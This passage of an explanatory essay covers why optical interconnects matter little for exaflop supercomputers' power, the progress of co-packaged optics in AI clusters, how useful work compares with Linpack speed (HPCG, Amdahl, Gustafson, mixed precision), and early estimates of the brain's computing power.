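Optical fibre carries more bits per second over longer distances than electrical cable, but the first bit arrives no sooner. Light in glass travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and an electrical pulse in a good cable is about as fast. MIT Technology Review (2011) attributed the advantage to light signals that "move significantly faster than electrical ones", which is wrong, or at least misleading, for links between boards and racks.

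### How a silicon photonic link works

*VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) describes how a processor sends out its data as electrical signals on hundreds of slow connections, each carrying about 4 gigabits a second. A circuit at the edge of the chip merges these signals into a few much faster streams, which are still electrical.

A laser supplies a steady beam of infrared light. Silicon emits light very poorly, so the laser is usually a separate component made of another material, and its beam enters the chip through a fibre. A modulator then encodes the data by switching the beam's brightness up and down.

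One common type of modulator is a microring, a tiny ring of silicon beside the path of the beam. Light leaks from the path into the ring if a whole number of its wavelengths fits around it. A voltage slightly changes how fast light travels in the silicon, which changes the wavelength that fits, so switching the voltage either diverts the beam into the ring or lets it continue along its path. Microrings are very small and fast, but heat also changes the speed of light in silicon, so they drift out of tune when the chip warms up.

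The light travels across the chip in a waveguide, a thin strip of silicon surrounded by glass. It reflects off the boundary with the glass and stays inside the silicon, even around bends with a radius of 2 thousandths of a millimetre. IBM's waveguides lost up to 3 decibels per centimetre, which is about half the light's power. That loss is acceptable across a chip but too high across a room, so for longer distances the light passes into a fibre.

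Several beams can share one fibre if each has its own wavelength, since beams of different colours pass through each other without mixing. A filter called a multiplexer merges the beams at one end of the fibre, and a second filter separates them at the other end. IBM's transceiver had six wavelengths, which at 20 gigabits a second each would carry 120 gigabits a second in one fibre.

At the far end, the light falls on a photodetector. IBM's was made of germanium, which absorbs infrared light and releases electrons, producing a small current that rises and falls with the brightness. An amplifier strengthens the current, and another circuit splits the fast data stream back into slower ones for the receiving processor.

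Converting signals to light and back takes energy. In IBM's demonstration, the modulator's driver circuit used 36 milliwatts at 5 gigabits a second, and the receiver's amplifiers used 28 milliwatts. That is 7.2 and 5.6 pJ per bit, for a total of 12.8, not counting the laser. These were test circuits made with an old manufacturing process, and IBM expected to improve them, but it had not yet shown a link that saved energy.

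### Why copper fades with distance

A copper wire resists the flow of current and turns part of the signal into heat. At high frequencies the current crowds into a thin layer at the wire's surface, which raises the resistance. The insulation also absorbs energy. Doubling the data rate therefore increases the loss per centimetre. The pulses also smear into one another, so the chips at both ends need extra circuits to tell them apart.

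Optical fibre mostly avoids this problem. The infrared light in it oscillates more than 200 trillion times a second, so adding even 200 gigabits of data a second hardly changes its frequency. The glass therefore absorbs about the same share of the light at any data rate.

In a conventional network switch, an electrical signal at 200 gigabits a second loses 22 decibels, or more than 99% of its power, over the 15 to 30 centimetres between the switch chip and the optical module at the front of the box. Light loses under 0.3 decibels per kilometre in single-mode fibre, according to Kohli and Teissier, so it could travel more than 70 kilometres before losing as much.

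Copper still uses less energy than optical links over very short distances, because it needs no lasers or detectors. Converting a signal to light and back takes the same energy whether the signal travels a centimetre or a hundred metres, while the energy lost in a copper wire grows with its length. Optical links therefore save energy only beyond a certain distance, which shrinks as data rates rise.

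Arithmetic stays electronic for a different reason. A computer needs switches in which one signal controls another, and a transistor does this with very little energy. Two beams of light don't affect each other unless they meet in a special material, usually at high power. Optical parts are also much larger than transistors. IBM had already shrunk its devices to the limit set by the wavelength of light, and its wavelength filter still measured 360 by 170 thousandths of a millimetre, which is room for a great many transistors. IBM's Will Green told CIO that even optical links within a single chip were "not what we are claiming today".

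### How much power better links could save

Take an imaginary exaflop machine with three assumptions:

- it moves 0.8 bits between chips for every FLOP
- each bit costs 10 pJ to move
- everything else, including the arithmetic, memory and cooling, draws 20 megawatts.

The links then use 0.8 × 10 = 8 pJ per FLOP, or 8 megawatts at an exaflop. Suppose optical links need only a tenth of the energy per bit.

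| | Original links | Links 10 times as efficient | Links that use no energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links (MW) | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Everything else (MW) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total (MW) | 28 | 20.8 | 20 |
| Gain in FLOP per joule | – | 1.35 times | 1.40 times |

An owner who can supply 28 megawatts could use the saving to build a machine about 1.35 times as fast. If the links used no power at all, the machine could be 1.4 times as fast. Saving link power could give a thousandfold gain only if the links accounted for more than 99.9% of the power to begin with.

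The result depends heavily on how much data the machine moves. Green told CIO that an exascale network would have to carry exabytes per second. At an exaflop, one exabyte per second is 8 bits per FLOP, ten times the traffic in the example. The original links would then draw 80 megawatts and the efficient ones 8, so total power would fall from 100 megawatts to 28, a factor of 3.6. Someone who expected that much traffic had good reason to think an exaflop machine needed optics.

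The network cards in Frontier's 9,408 nodes can together send 0.94 petabytes a second, about a thousandth of what Green had in mind and only 0.007 bits per FLOP. A message crosses at most five links, counting the ones at each end. At 10 pJ per bit for each link, the whole network at full load would use under 0.4 of the machine's 21 megawatts to move bits. The example's 0.8 bits per FLOP is closer to the traffic between Frontier's GPUs and the memory stacks a few millimetres away, which short wires handle well. More efficient cables would therefore barely change the electricity bill of a machine like Frontier.

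Estimates for AI clusters are similar. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that moving the optical parts next to the switch chips in a large Nvidia cluster would cut network power by 23%. Because the network uses only 9% of the cluster's power, total power would fall by just 2%. A redesign with fewer layers of switches would save 48% of the network's power and 4% of the total.

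### More bandwidth and larger groups of chips

Bandwidth is a better reason to want optics than electricity. A processor that waits for data does no arithmetic, however fast it is, and a wider link shortens the wait. If a program computes for a fraction c of its running time and waits for data from other chips for the rest, then links with b times the bandwidth make it

1 ÷ (c + (1 − c)/b)

times as fast, provided that it was waiting for bandwidth and nothing else. With tenfold bandwidth, a program that computes half the time speeds up by 1.8, and one that computes a tenth of the time speeds up by 5.3. Linpack, which spends most of its time computing, would gain little. So better links can help real programs a great deal without moving a machine up the TOP500.

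Optics can also let more chips work as one. Nvidia's AI systems have two networks: a fast one that connects the GPUs within a rack and lets them share memory, and a slower one that connects the racks. According to Patel and colleagues, each Blackwell-generation GPU can send 7,200 gigabits a second over the fast network, nine times the 800 it can send over the slow one.

The fast network uses copper cables. At 200 gigabits a second per wire pair, Kohli and Teissier put the reach of a plain copper cable at about one metre, while Patel and colleagues put it at two metres at most. At these distances, all the GPUs have to sit in one or two racks. Nvidia's current rack holds 72 GPUs and more than 5,000 copper cables totalling 3.2 kilometres. Adding more GPUs makes the rack harder to cool and power. Optical links could let the same group spread over many racks. Huawei already joins 384 of its AI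 chips in such a group, and Huawei and Google have each planned groups of more than 9,000.

In the slower network, the number of ports on each switch matters as well. Suppose each switch has k ports. In a network with two layers, a bottom switch connects half its ports to computers and the other half to top switches, and each top switch can reach k bottom switches. The network therefore connects up to

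k × k/2 = k²/2

computers. With 128 ports that is 8,192, and with 512 ports it is 131,072. Mounting the optics beside the switch chip makes it easier to fit so many ports in one box, and a network that would have needed three layers can then manage with two. Patel and colleagues' larger savings come from removing that layer.

### How the first exaflop machines were wired

Green and colleagues showed a plan for a million optical links in Blue Waters, the 10-petaflop machine IBM was designing for the University of Illinois. The machine would have contained about as many optical channels as all the parallel optical links then in use worldwide. The plan used separate optical modules rather than the new silicon photonic chips.

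IBM withdrew from the Blue Waters project in August 2011 because the machine had become more complex and expensive than the company had expected. Cray then built a different machine under the same name.

IBM's photonics team continued its work and in March 2012 showed a chip that could move a terabit of data a second, with 48 holes to let light through, according to Physics Today's *IBM develops superfast optical computer chip* (2012). Later that year IBM announced that it had moved silicon nanophotonics to a commercial production line with 90-nanometre transistors, down from 130 in the demonstration. By then it was promoting the technology as an answer to "Big Data", for links from a few centimetres to a few kilometres long.

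The American exaflop machines reached an exaflop without optics on the processor, the new part of IBM's announcement. Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan all use HPE's Slingshot network, in which copper cables join the switches within each group of nodes and optical cables make the longer runs between groups. The lasers and detectors are in the plugs at the ends of the optical cables, and the processors send and receive only electrical signals. Optical cables were useful in a machine the size of a large hall, but supercomputers already had them in 2010.

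### Google's switches made of mirrors

Google's optical circuit switch, Palomar, uses tiny tilting mirrors to steer each beam of light from one fibre into another. An ordinary network switch converts incoming light into electrical signals, reads the address on each packet of data, and converts the packet back into light. Because Palomar does no conversion, it uses no energy to process individual bits and will still work when the data rate goes up.

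According to *Mission Apollo* (2022), a paper by Google's engineers, the Palomar optical circuit switch connects any of 136 inputs to any of 136 outputs and loses at most 2 decibels, or a little over a third of the light. Google had by then used optical circuit switching in its data centres for nearly a decade. The engineers wrote that Palomar costs less per port than ordinary switches with equivalent throughput, but they gave no figures.

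The mirrors take milliseconds to move. That is too slow to redirect individual packets, because a link running at 200 gigabits a second could send 200 million bits in one millisecond. Google instead sets the mirrors to suit a job and keeps them fixed while it runs.

*TPU v4* (2023) describes how this works in an AI supercomputer. Google's engineers arranged its processors in cubes of 4 × 4 × 4, with 64 chips to a rack, and wired each cube with copper. Optical links run from the faces of each cube through Palomar switches to other racks. If a rack breaks down, the operators can turn the mirrors in the switches to connect another rack in its place.

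Links inside the rack stayed copper because an optical link cost more than ten times as much as an electrical one. In such a grid, each chip connects to six neighbours and each link joins two chips, which makes 192 links for every 64 chips. Of these, 144 lie inside the cube, so three-quarters of the connections are copper.

### Optics beside the switch chip

Most optical links in data centres still start in a pluggable transceiver, a module about the size of a finger that slides into the front of a switch. Sending the electrical signal from the switch chip to the module takes about 3.5 pJ per bit, and the module contains a processor to clean up the signal. Co-packaged optics removes most of this electrical path by placing the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip. This cuts the electrical loss from 22 decibels to about 4, according to NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged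 Optics for Better Power Efficiency*.

Kohli and Teissier estimate the energy for a whole link, including the electronics at both ends:

| Link | Energy per bit (pJ) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Copper cable, up to about 1 metre | 5 | typical |
| Pluggable optics with signal processor | 13.5 | typical |
| Pluggable optics without signal processor | 10 | typical |
| Co-packaged optics from Nvidia and Broadcom | 8 | current designs |
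| Co-packaged optics with directly switched lasers | 2 | expected, from a prototype |

By these figures, the current designs from Nvidia and Broadcom use less energy than either kind of pluggable optics but more than a short copper cable. Only the design in the last row would use less than copper. That estimate deserves some caution because Kohli and Teissier argue for the design's lasers, which switch on and off without a modulator. The prototype's optical parts used 0.9 pJ per bit, and the rest of the 2 pJ is a projection.

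#### Measured power

The best measurements come from Meta, which has tested switches made by the chip company Broadcom. A pluggable module used about 15 watts to carry 800 gigabits a second (18.8 pJ per bit), as Patel and colleagues report, and Broadcom's co-packaged optics used 5.4 watts (6.8 pJ per bit), making them 2.8 times as efficient. The same improvement in the links of the imaginary machine above would reduce its total power from 28 megawatts to 22.9, a factor of 1.22.

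Nvidia claims larger power savings for its own switches. It has advertised a 3.5-fold gain in power efficiency, and more recently a fivefold reduction in power, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers*. No customer seems to have published a test of either figure.

Some engineers want to reach 1 pJ per bit by running each lane more slowly. A link can use hundreds of lanes in a bundle of fibres, each carrying a few gigabits a second. Lanes this slow need no signal processor and no circuit to merge slow streams into fast ones. Microsoft has built such a link with microscopic LEDs, but its optical parts still use 3.6 pJ per bit because the LEDs turn only about 1% of electrical power into light. Kohli and Teissier think slow lasers could bring the whole link down to 0.75 pJ per bit, though nobody has yet demonstrated that.

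#### Reliability and repair

Operators of AI clusters worry more about broken links than about power, because one failure can interrupt a training run on thousands of chips. At a conference in October 2025, Drew Alduino, Meta's director of optical infrastructure, said that co-packaged optics had run about five times as long between failures as pluggable modules, according to Converge Digest's *PECC Summit* (2025). Meta had tested the co-packaged optics for 15 million device-hours and the pluggable modules for 2 million. Its tests passed 50 million device-hours in 2026, but Alduino still called the data "evolving", Converge Digest reports.

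ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly* gives the time between failures for a co-packaged optical device as 2.5 million hours. A cluster with 100,000 of these devices would have a failure about once a day. With pluggable modules a fifth as reliable, it would have one every five hours.

Broadcom (2025) has also publicised a million hours of operation at Meta without a link flap, a brief loss of connection. This is limited evidence about large clusters, because one with 100,000 links accumulates a million link-hours in ten hours. The result is consistent with such a cluster having no flaps, or one or two a day.

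The main drawback of co-packaged optics is that they are harder to repair. A technician can swap a pluggable module in seconds while the rest of the switch keeps running. If a co-packaged part fails, the operator may have to replace the whole switch and lose every connection through it. Nvidia and Broadcom reduce the risk by keeping the lasers, which wear out sooner than most parts, in a separate plug-in unit. Meta is looking at designs that technicians could repair on site. Alduino said the question for Meta was now "should we deploy it at scale?" rather than whether the industry could build such optics.

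Yi and Wilkerson (2026), in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*, argue that engineers have concentrated too much on energy per bit. A package works only if all its parts work, so their yields multiply. With five parts that each have a 95% yield, only 77% of finished packages work. Heat is also a problem because a change of a few degrees can detune a microring, and the processors next to it give off hundreds of watts. Keeping the rings in tune uses some of the energy that the shorter wires save. Yi and Wilkerson don't report how much, but Meta's figures suggest that a large saving remains, at least beside a switch chip. The heat would be worse beside a GPU or stacked on top of one. Broadcom (2026) also sells a compromise that puts the optics close to the chip but outside its package.

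#### Deployment

Co-packaged optics went into commercial AI clusters in 2026. *Spectrum-X Photonics* reports that the cloud company Lambda put Nvidia's first switch with co-packaged optics into production in June. Nvidia began shipping a larger model with a throughput of up to 400 terabits a second to selected partners the same month (Asianet Newsable, *Nvidia, TSMC start shipping next-gen CPO switches for AI data centers*). StorageReview lists Microsoft, Oracle and IBM's cloud business among the early adopters.

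Nvidia describes the larger switch as in "full production", but the market analysts TrendForce found in July that Nvidia was supplying only some partners and that Broadcom's shipments were also limited, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*. Too many of the optical parts are defective, and factories are short of capacity for silicon photonics and for advanced packaging, which AI processors also need. TrendForce expects large volumes in 2027 and 2028, according to the Taiwanese news report *CPO交換器正式跨入量產 輝達、博通小量出貨但三大瓶頸浮現* from 聯合新聞網.

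Buyers have little financial reason to adopt these optics quickly. Patel and colleagues estimate that the optical parts for one of Nvidia's switches cost about $36,000 to make, half the price of the pluggable modules they replace. With Nvidia's profit margin added, the buyer may pay $80,000 to $90,000 for them. The buyer still saves on the network as a whole, but the total cost of the cluster falls by only 3%, or by up to 7% if the network has one fewer layer of switches.

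All these products put optics beside the switch chip. Nvidia still uses copper between GPUs in the same rack. Its networking chief, Gilad Shainer, said in June 2026 that the company's policy was to use copper wherever possible because it is cheap, reliable and uses little power (聯合新聞網's *研發走向量產！輝達結盟台積電布局CPO交換器 下半年產能點火*). Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to still use copper there in 2027 and 2028. They think the large cloud companies will start putting optics next to the AI processors themselves by the end of the decade, about twenty years after IBM's announcement.

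## Does an exaflop machine do a thousand times more useful work?

El Capitan, the fastest American supercomputer, runs Linpack at 1,809 petaflops. On two other tests it reached 17.41 petaflops and 16,700 petaflops, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* (2025). The highest speed is 959 times the lowest, so the choice of test makes almost as much difference as the jump from petaflop to exaflop. The computer is slowest on the test where it spends most of its time waiting for data, and fastest on the one where it does most of its arithmetic on lower-precision numbers.

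### Sparse equations and the HPCG test

The slow test is HPCG, short for High-Performance Conjugate Gradient. Like Linpack, it solves a system of linear equations, but its system is sparse, meaning that almost all the coefficients are zero. Sparse systems arise when a program represents space as a grid of points. In a simulation of heat spreading through a block of metal, for example, the temperature at each point depends directly only on the temperatures at neighbouring points. In HPCG, each point has up to 26 neighbours on a three-dimensional grid, so each equation has at most 27 non-zero coefficients, even with billions of unknowns.

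HPCG starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it. At each step, it multiplies the coefficients by the current values, measures how far the result is from what it should be, and uses that error to choose a correction.

Multiplying a coefficient by a value and adding the product to a running total takes two operations. The coefficient occupies eight bytes, and the program typically needs another four to record which unknown it belongs to. That makes 12 bytes for two operations, or 6 bytes per FLOP. Linpack can reuse a block of numbers hundreds of times while it is near the processor, but HPCG uses each coefficient once and then has to fetch the next. Frontier's GPUs can read 1.23 × 10^17 bytes a second from their memory, which gives an upper limit of about

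1.23 × 10^17 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.05 × 10^16 FLOP/s,

or 20.5 petaflops. In practice the memory delivers 79% to 84% of its advertised speed, according to measurements in the architecture paper *Frontier*, which lowers the limit to 16 or 17 petaflops. Frontier's HPCG score is 14.05. Faster arithmetic units would barely raise it.

Communication accounts for some of the rest. The processors exchange values along the edges of their parts of the grid, and at every step they must all add up a few totals before any can continue. In a test of Frontier's network, adding up one small number across many nodes took 51.5 microseconds on average. At its first Linpack speed, Frontier could have done 57 trillion operations in that time.

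The scores below come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). JUPITER Booster, the fifth exaflop machine, has no HPCG result.

| Machine | Linpack (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as share of Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |

Fugaku, a Japanese machine from 2020, has a third of Frontier's Linpack speed but beats it on HPCG. Each of its processors has fast memory in the same package, and together they can read about a third more data per second than Frontier's GPUs. A buyer whose programs resemble HPCG would have gained no speed by replacing Fugaku with Frontier.

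Real programs differ, so El Capitan's HPCG result doesn't justify TOP500's description of it as the best machine for "real-world application performance". LSMS, for example, which calculates how electrons behave in metals and other materials, spends most of its time on dense equations, so it has more in common with Linpack than with HPCG. Kogge and Dally prefer HPCG to Linpack as a measure of Frontier, while the engineers who described Frontier prefer to time the programs that scientists run.

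We can also infer little about the size of the jump from a score of 1%. If Roadrunner had achieved 1% of its Linpack speed on HPCG, an exaflop machine at 1% would still be a thousand times faster. Nobody can check Roadrunner's share, because HPCG was created after the machine. But memory speed has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed, so the gain on sparse problems was probably well below a thousandfold.

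### Amdahl's law

Even a program that never waits for memory may not speed up a thousandfold. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, pointed out that some parts of a job run on only one processor at a time, however many are available. Reading a set of instructions is one example, and so is a calculation in which every step needs the result of the step before. If such parts take up a share s of the running time on one processor, and N processors divide the rest equally, then

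speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose a job takes 1,000 hours on one processor, and one of those hours, or 0.1%, is work that can't be split among processors. A thousand processors finish the other 999 hours of work in just under one hour. The job then takes about two hours, a speedup of about 500, and for half of that time 999 processors do nothing. Even a million processors would need slightly more than an hour, because the work that can't be split still takes an hour, so the speedup can never quite reach 1,000.

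The speedup falls quickly as s, the share of the work that cannot run in parallel, increases. With a thousand processors, the speedup is at most 91 times if s is 1% and 9.9 times if s is 10%.

Frontier, an exaflop machine, does about a billion operations at once. By the same formula, a program can use half of that capacity only if s is no more than about one part in a billion.

### Running a larger problem

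In 1988 John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories objected that people who buy a bigger computer usually use it to run a bigger job in about the same time. The part of the job that must run on a single processor often stays about the same size, while the rest grows with the machine.

Imagine a thousand processors running for 1,000 hours, of which one hour goes on work for a single processor. To do the whole job alone, one processor would need that hour plus 999 × 1,000 hours, or 999,001 hours in total. The larger machine is therefore 999 times as fast. In general,

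speedup = s + (1 − s) × N,

where s is now the share of the time on the large machine.

Amdahl's formula gives the gain from solving the same problem faster (strong scaling), while Gustafson's gives the gain from solving a larger problem in the same time (weak scaling). Many programs on Frontier do well by Gustafson's measure. Shift, which tracks neutrons through a nuclear reactor, kept 97.8% of its efficiency when its programmers went from one node to 8,192 and enlarged the problem to match. GESTS, a turbulence program, used a grid of 32,768 points in each direction, more than 35 trillion in all. In 2023 no computer other than Frontier had enough memory for a grid that size.

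Amdahl's limit still partly applies to larger problems, though, if the program simulates something that changes over time. In a weather model, halving the distance between grid points in all three dimensions gives eight times as many points. The model generally also needs time steps half as long to remain accurate and stable, so the work increases sixteenfold. A thousandfold increase in speed therefore makes the grid only about 5.6 times finer, since 5.6^4 is roughly 1,000. The model must also run about 5.6 times as many time steps, one after another. If the extra speed comes from a thousand times as many processors, each one handles less than a fifth as many points as before, so it spends more of its time exchanging data.

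Some scientists have no use for a larger problem. A materials scientist, for example, may want to simulate the same few thousand atoms for longer. EXAALT, a program for studying materials in nuclear reactors, covers longer periods by running many copies of a small system at once and joining the pieces into one long history. The method suits solids, whose atoms mostly vibrate in place and only occasionally change their arrangement. On Frontier, EXAALT ran 13,856 simulations at once, each with 4,000 atoms, to study the surface of tungsten.

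### What scientists gained on Frontier

The Department of Energy set up the Exascale Computing Project to prepare scientific programs for the new machines. Its main target was for programs to run 50 times as fast as they had on the department's older computers of about 20 petaflops. An exaflop is 50 times 20 petaflops, so a program that met the target had sped up in proportion to the hardware's nominal speed. A second group of programs had to run at least four times as fast as on Summit, Frontier's predecessor.

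The programmers measured useful output, such as particles updated per second, instead of FLOP/s. A better method that needs fewer operations therefore counts as a gain. These are the results in *Frontier*:

| Program | Subject | Earlier machine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WarpX | particle accelerators | Cori | 500 times |
| EXAALT | reactor materials | Mira | 398.5 times |
| ExaSky | structure of the universe | Theta | 234 times |
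| WDMApp | fusion plasmas | Titan | 150 times |
| ExaSMR | small nuclear reactors | Titan | 70 times |
| Cholla | astrophysics | Summit | 20 times |
| LSMS | electrons in materials | Summit | 7.5 times |
| GESTS | turbulence | Summit | 5.9 times |
| CoMet | comparison of large datasets | Summit | 5.2 times |
| PIConGPU | laser-driven plasmas | Summit | 4.7 times |
| AthenaPK | magnetised gas in galaxies | Summit | 4.6 times |

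All eleven beat their targets, but they are not a random sample. The department chose the programs, paid teams to adapt them, and had results for only some of them by then. The Exascale Computing Project's *ECP Overview* (2024) reports that 10 of the 11 programs with the main performance target had met it by April 2024, and the project needed only six to count as a success.

The baselines are less consistent than they appear in the table. *ECP Update* (Kothe, Diachin and Hart, 2022) also gives a gain of about 500 for WarpX, but the comparison is with an older machine, Edison, and an earlier program, Warp. ExaSMR's figure of 70 is an average of a gain of 54 for the neutrons and 99.6 for the cooling water, with more weight given to the smaller gain.

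#### How much came from better software

Kogge warned in a 2011 article that a machine with 1,000 times the flops would probably deliver only 10 to 100 times the useful computing. Realistic programs then used 5% to 10% of a machine's peak speed, and he expected that share to fall sharply as the number of cores grew.

The results look much better than Kogge warned. Four of the five programs in the 50-times group improved more than 100-fold, measured against machines that were already about ten times as fast as the leading ones of 2010. But Kogge was writing about hardware, and much of the gain came from rewriting the programs.

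EXAALT is the clearest case. Its programmers rewrote almost all of the part that calculates the forces between atoms, and this alone made it about 25 times as fast on a single GPU of the type used in Summit. Dividing the total speedup of 398.5 by 25 leaves a factor of about 16 for everything else. Frontier's peak speed at its debut was about 80 times that of a 20-petaflop machine, and the EXAALT run used three-quarters of Frontier, so the nominal increase was about 60 times. The old program would have got roughly a quarter of that. This is still better than the 1% to 10% that Kogge feared (10 to 100 times out of a possible 1,000).

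LSMS allows a more direct comparison, because its team ran both the old and new versions on Summit. In a simulation of about a million atoms, the new version did 6.9 times as much useful work per second as the old one. Running the new version on 87% of Frontier increased that rate by another factor of 3.3. Cholla's team likewise attributes a four- to fivefold gain to better algorithms, which leaves a four- to fivefold gain from the hardware.

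Frontier ran Linpack nearly eight times as fast as Summit. Most of the programs in the Summit group seem to have run three to six times as fast because of the machine itself. So from Summit to Frontier, real programs got perhaps half of Linpack's speedup.

Better communication helped in some cases. AthenaPK ran only 1.2 times as fast on one Frontier node as on one Summit node, and its full run used twice as many nodes. Together, these would make the full run 2.4 times as fast, but the measured gain was 4.6 times. On Summit, the program lost more than half its speed per node when run across the whole machine, compared with 4% on Frontier. The engineers credit Frontier's direct connection between the network cards and the GPUs.

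A thousandfold increase in useful work is therefore realistic for a program whose owners have the resources to rewrite it. An old program limited by memory speed gains much less.

### Why shorter numbers are faster

The test on which El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops does most of its arithmetic at lower precision. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, and a common 16-bit format has 11. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes 53 × 53 = 2,809 small products for 64-bit numbers and 11 × 11 = 121 for 16-bit numbers. A circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers can therefore be many times smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Shorter numbers also take up less memory, and a link can deliver four 16-bit numbers or eight 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to deliver one 64-bit number.

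Using the 16-bit format reduces accuracy. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to 1 gives 1 again.

Training an AI model tolerates such errors better than a long simulation does. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in many small steps, each based on a random sample of the data. This sampling already makes the steps imprecise, and small rounding errors add little to that imprecision. Many of the errors cancel out in the long sums that make up most of the computation, and later steps can correct some of what remains. Programmers still have to keep small updates like the 0.0001 above from vanishing, typically by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights and adding up long sums at higher precision.

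#### Solving equations with mixed precision

HPL-MxP applies the same idea to Linpack's dense equations. The program does the elimination with low-precision numbers, which gives a rough solution. It then puts that solution into the original equations at 64-bit precision, measures the error, and reuses the elimination to solve for a correction. After a few rounds, the answer is about as accurate as Linpack's. The corrections take far fewer operations than the elimination, so nearly all the work is at low precision.

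El Capitan's HPL-MxP score is 9.2 times its Linpack score, according to TOP500. The ratio is 11.5 for Aurora and 8.4 for Frontier. It is only 3.6 for LineShine, which has no separate circuits for short numbers. LineShine leads the Linpack ranking, but its HPL-MxP score of 7.92 exaflops is less than half of El Capitan's. CHIE-4, a machine with Nvidia's AI chips at the Japanese company SoftBank, has the highest ratio, 24.4.

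The difference is larger still in machines built mainly for AI. Lux, which AMD and the Department of Energy developed for Oak Ridge, entered the TOP500 at number 14 in November 2026. It has these peak speeds, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026):

- 64-bit numbers: 317 petaflops
- 8-bit numbers: 20 exaflops
- 4-bit numbers: 40 exaflops.

Lux thus has a speed of a third of an exaflop for most scientific programs and 20 exaflops for AI training. Its 8-bit speed is 63 times its 64-bit speed. Since an 8-bit number is an eighth as long as a 64-bit one, most of that ratio comes from how the designers divided up the chip. *Ride the Wave*, an essay on the future of scientific computing, describes a general shift from high-precision hardware to reduced-precision hardware for AI.

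National totals are even easier to misread. China's "intelligent computing capacity" reached 2,592 exaflops by the end of September 2026, according to an official cited in Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026). The newspaper notes that this total does not refer to 64-bit arithmetic, as Linpack speeds do, so it means very little that the total is 132 times the combined Linpack speed of the TOP500 list.

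### Rival dates for the first exaflop

Several systems passed 10^18 operations a second before Frontier did, most of them by other definitions.

| Date | System | Speed | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Summit | 1.8 exaflops | analysis of genetic data, mostly with short numbers |
| March 2020 | Folding@home | over 1 exaflop | combined speed of volunteers' computers |
| June 2020 | Fugaku | 1.42 exaflops | HPL-MxP, then called HPL-AI |
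| Spring 2021 | Chinese machines | about 1 exaflop | press reports, with no TOP500 entry |
| June 2022 | Frontier | 1.102 exaflops | Linpack |

Summit's peak speed was 0.2 exaflops with 64-bit numbers and 3.3 with 16-bit numbers, so it could pass an exaflop only on work that tolerates low precision. Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move, sends small, separate pieces of work to hundreds of thousands of computers in homes and offices. These computers hardly need to communicate with one another. They would be extremely slow on Linpack, where every processor depends on results from others.

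Only the Chinese machines could have beaten Frontier in 64-bit arithmetic, the standard used to measure Frontier. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) treats it as known that China has several exaflop-class machines.

The trend a forecaster draws depends on the date chosen for the first exaflop machine. If the jump from Roadrunner ended with Summit instead of Frontier, it took ten years instead of fourteen, and the average doubling time falls from nearly 17 months to 12. Summit's date would make the 2010 hope look correct, but only by comparing Roadrunner's 64-bit speed with Summit's speed on much shorter numbers. For scientific computing, the fair comparison is with Frontier or the Chinese machines. No machine has yet reached an exaflop on HPCG, and LineShine would have to be 45 times as fast to do so.

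## Is an exaflop enough to match a human brain?

On 2 December 2010, the day after IBM presented its optical chips, Amara Angelica wrote about them on the website of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. She put the human brain at an estimated 10^16 operations a second, so an exaflop computer in 2018 would be 100 times as fast. She added that intelligence would also require software.

Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had been making a longer version of this argument for years. It has four premises:

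- A computer can do the brain's work with some number of FLOP/s.
- That number is about 10^16.
- Supercomputers will pass it by a date that one can predict from past growth.
- Once the hardware exists, human-level AI is near.

Moravec (1998) says in *Power and Presence* that the growth of computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines.

Researchers have argued most about how many FLOP/s it takes to match a human brain. Published estimates range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, according to *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a summary by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts. An exaflop is a million times the lowest estimate and one ten-billionth of the highest.

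### Counting the brain's signals

The brain has about 100 billion neurons, cells that send one another electrical and chemical signals. When a neuron fires, a brief electrical pulse runs down its output fibre to junctions called synapses. At each synapse, the pulse raises or lowers another neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A neuron fires when its voltage passes a threshold.

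A program can represent one signal by adding the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which takes one FLOP. The most common type of estimate counts these additions:

neurons × synapses per neuron × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute list the values that Kurzweil used in 1999 in their report *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). He assumed 1,000 synapses per neuron and 200 calculations a second at each, so the brain comes to

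10^11 × 10^3 × 200 × 1 = 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

The most thorough attempt to check such figures is Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain*. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. His values give a low and a high figure:

- low: 10^11 × 10^3 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s
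- high: 10^11 × 10^4 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s.

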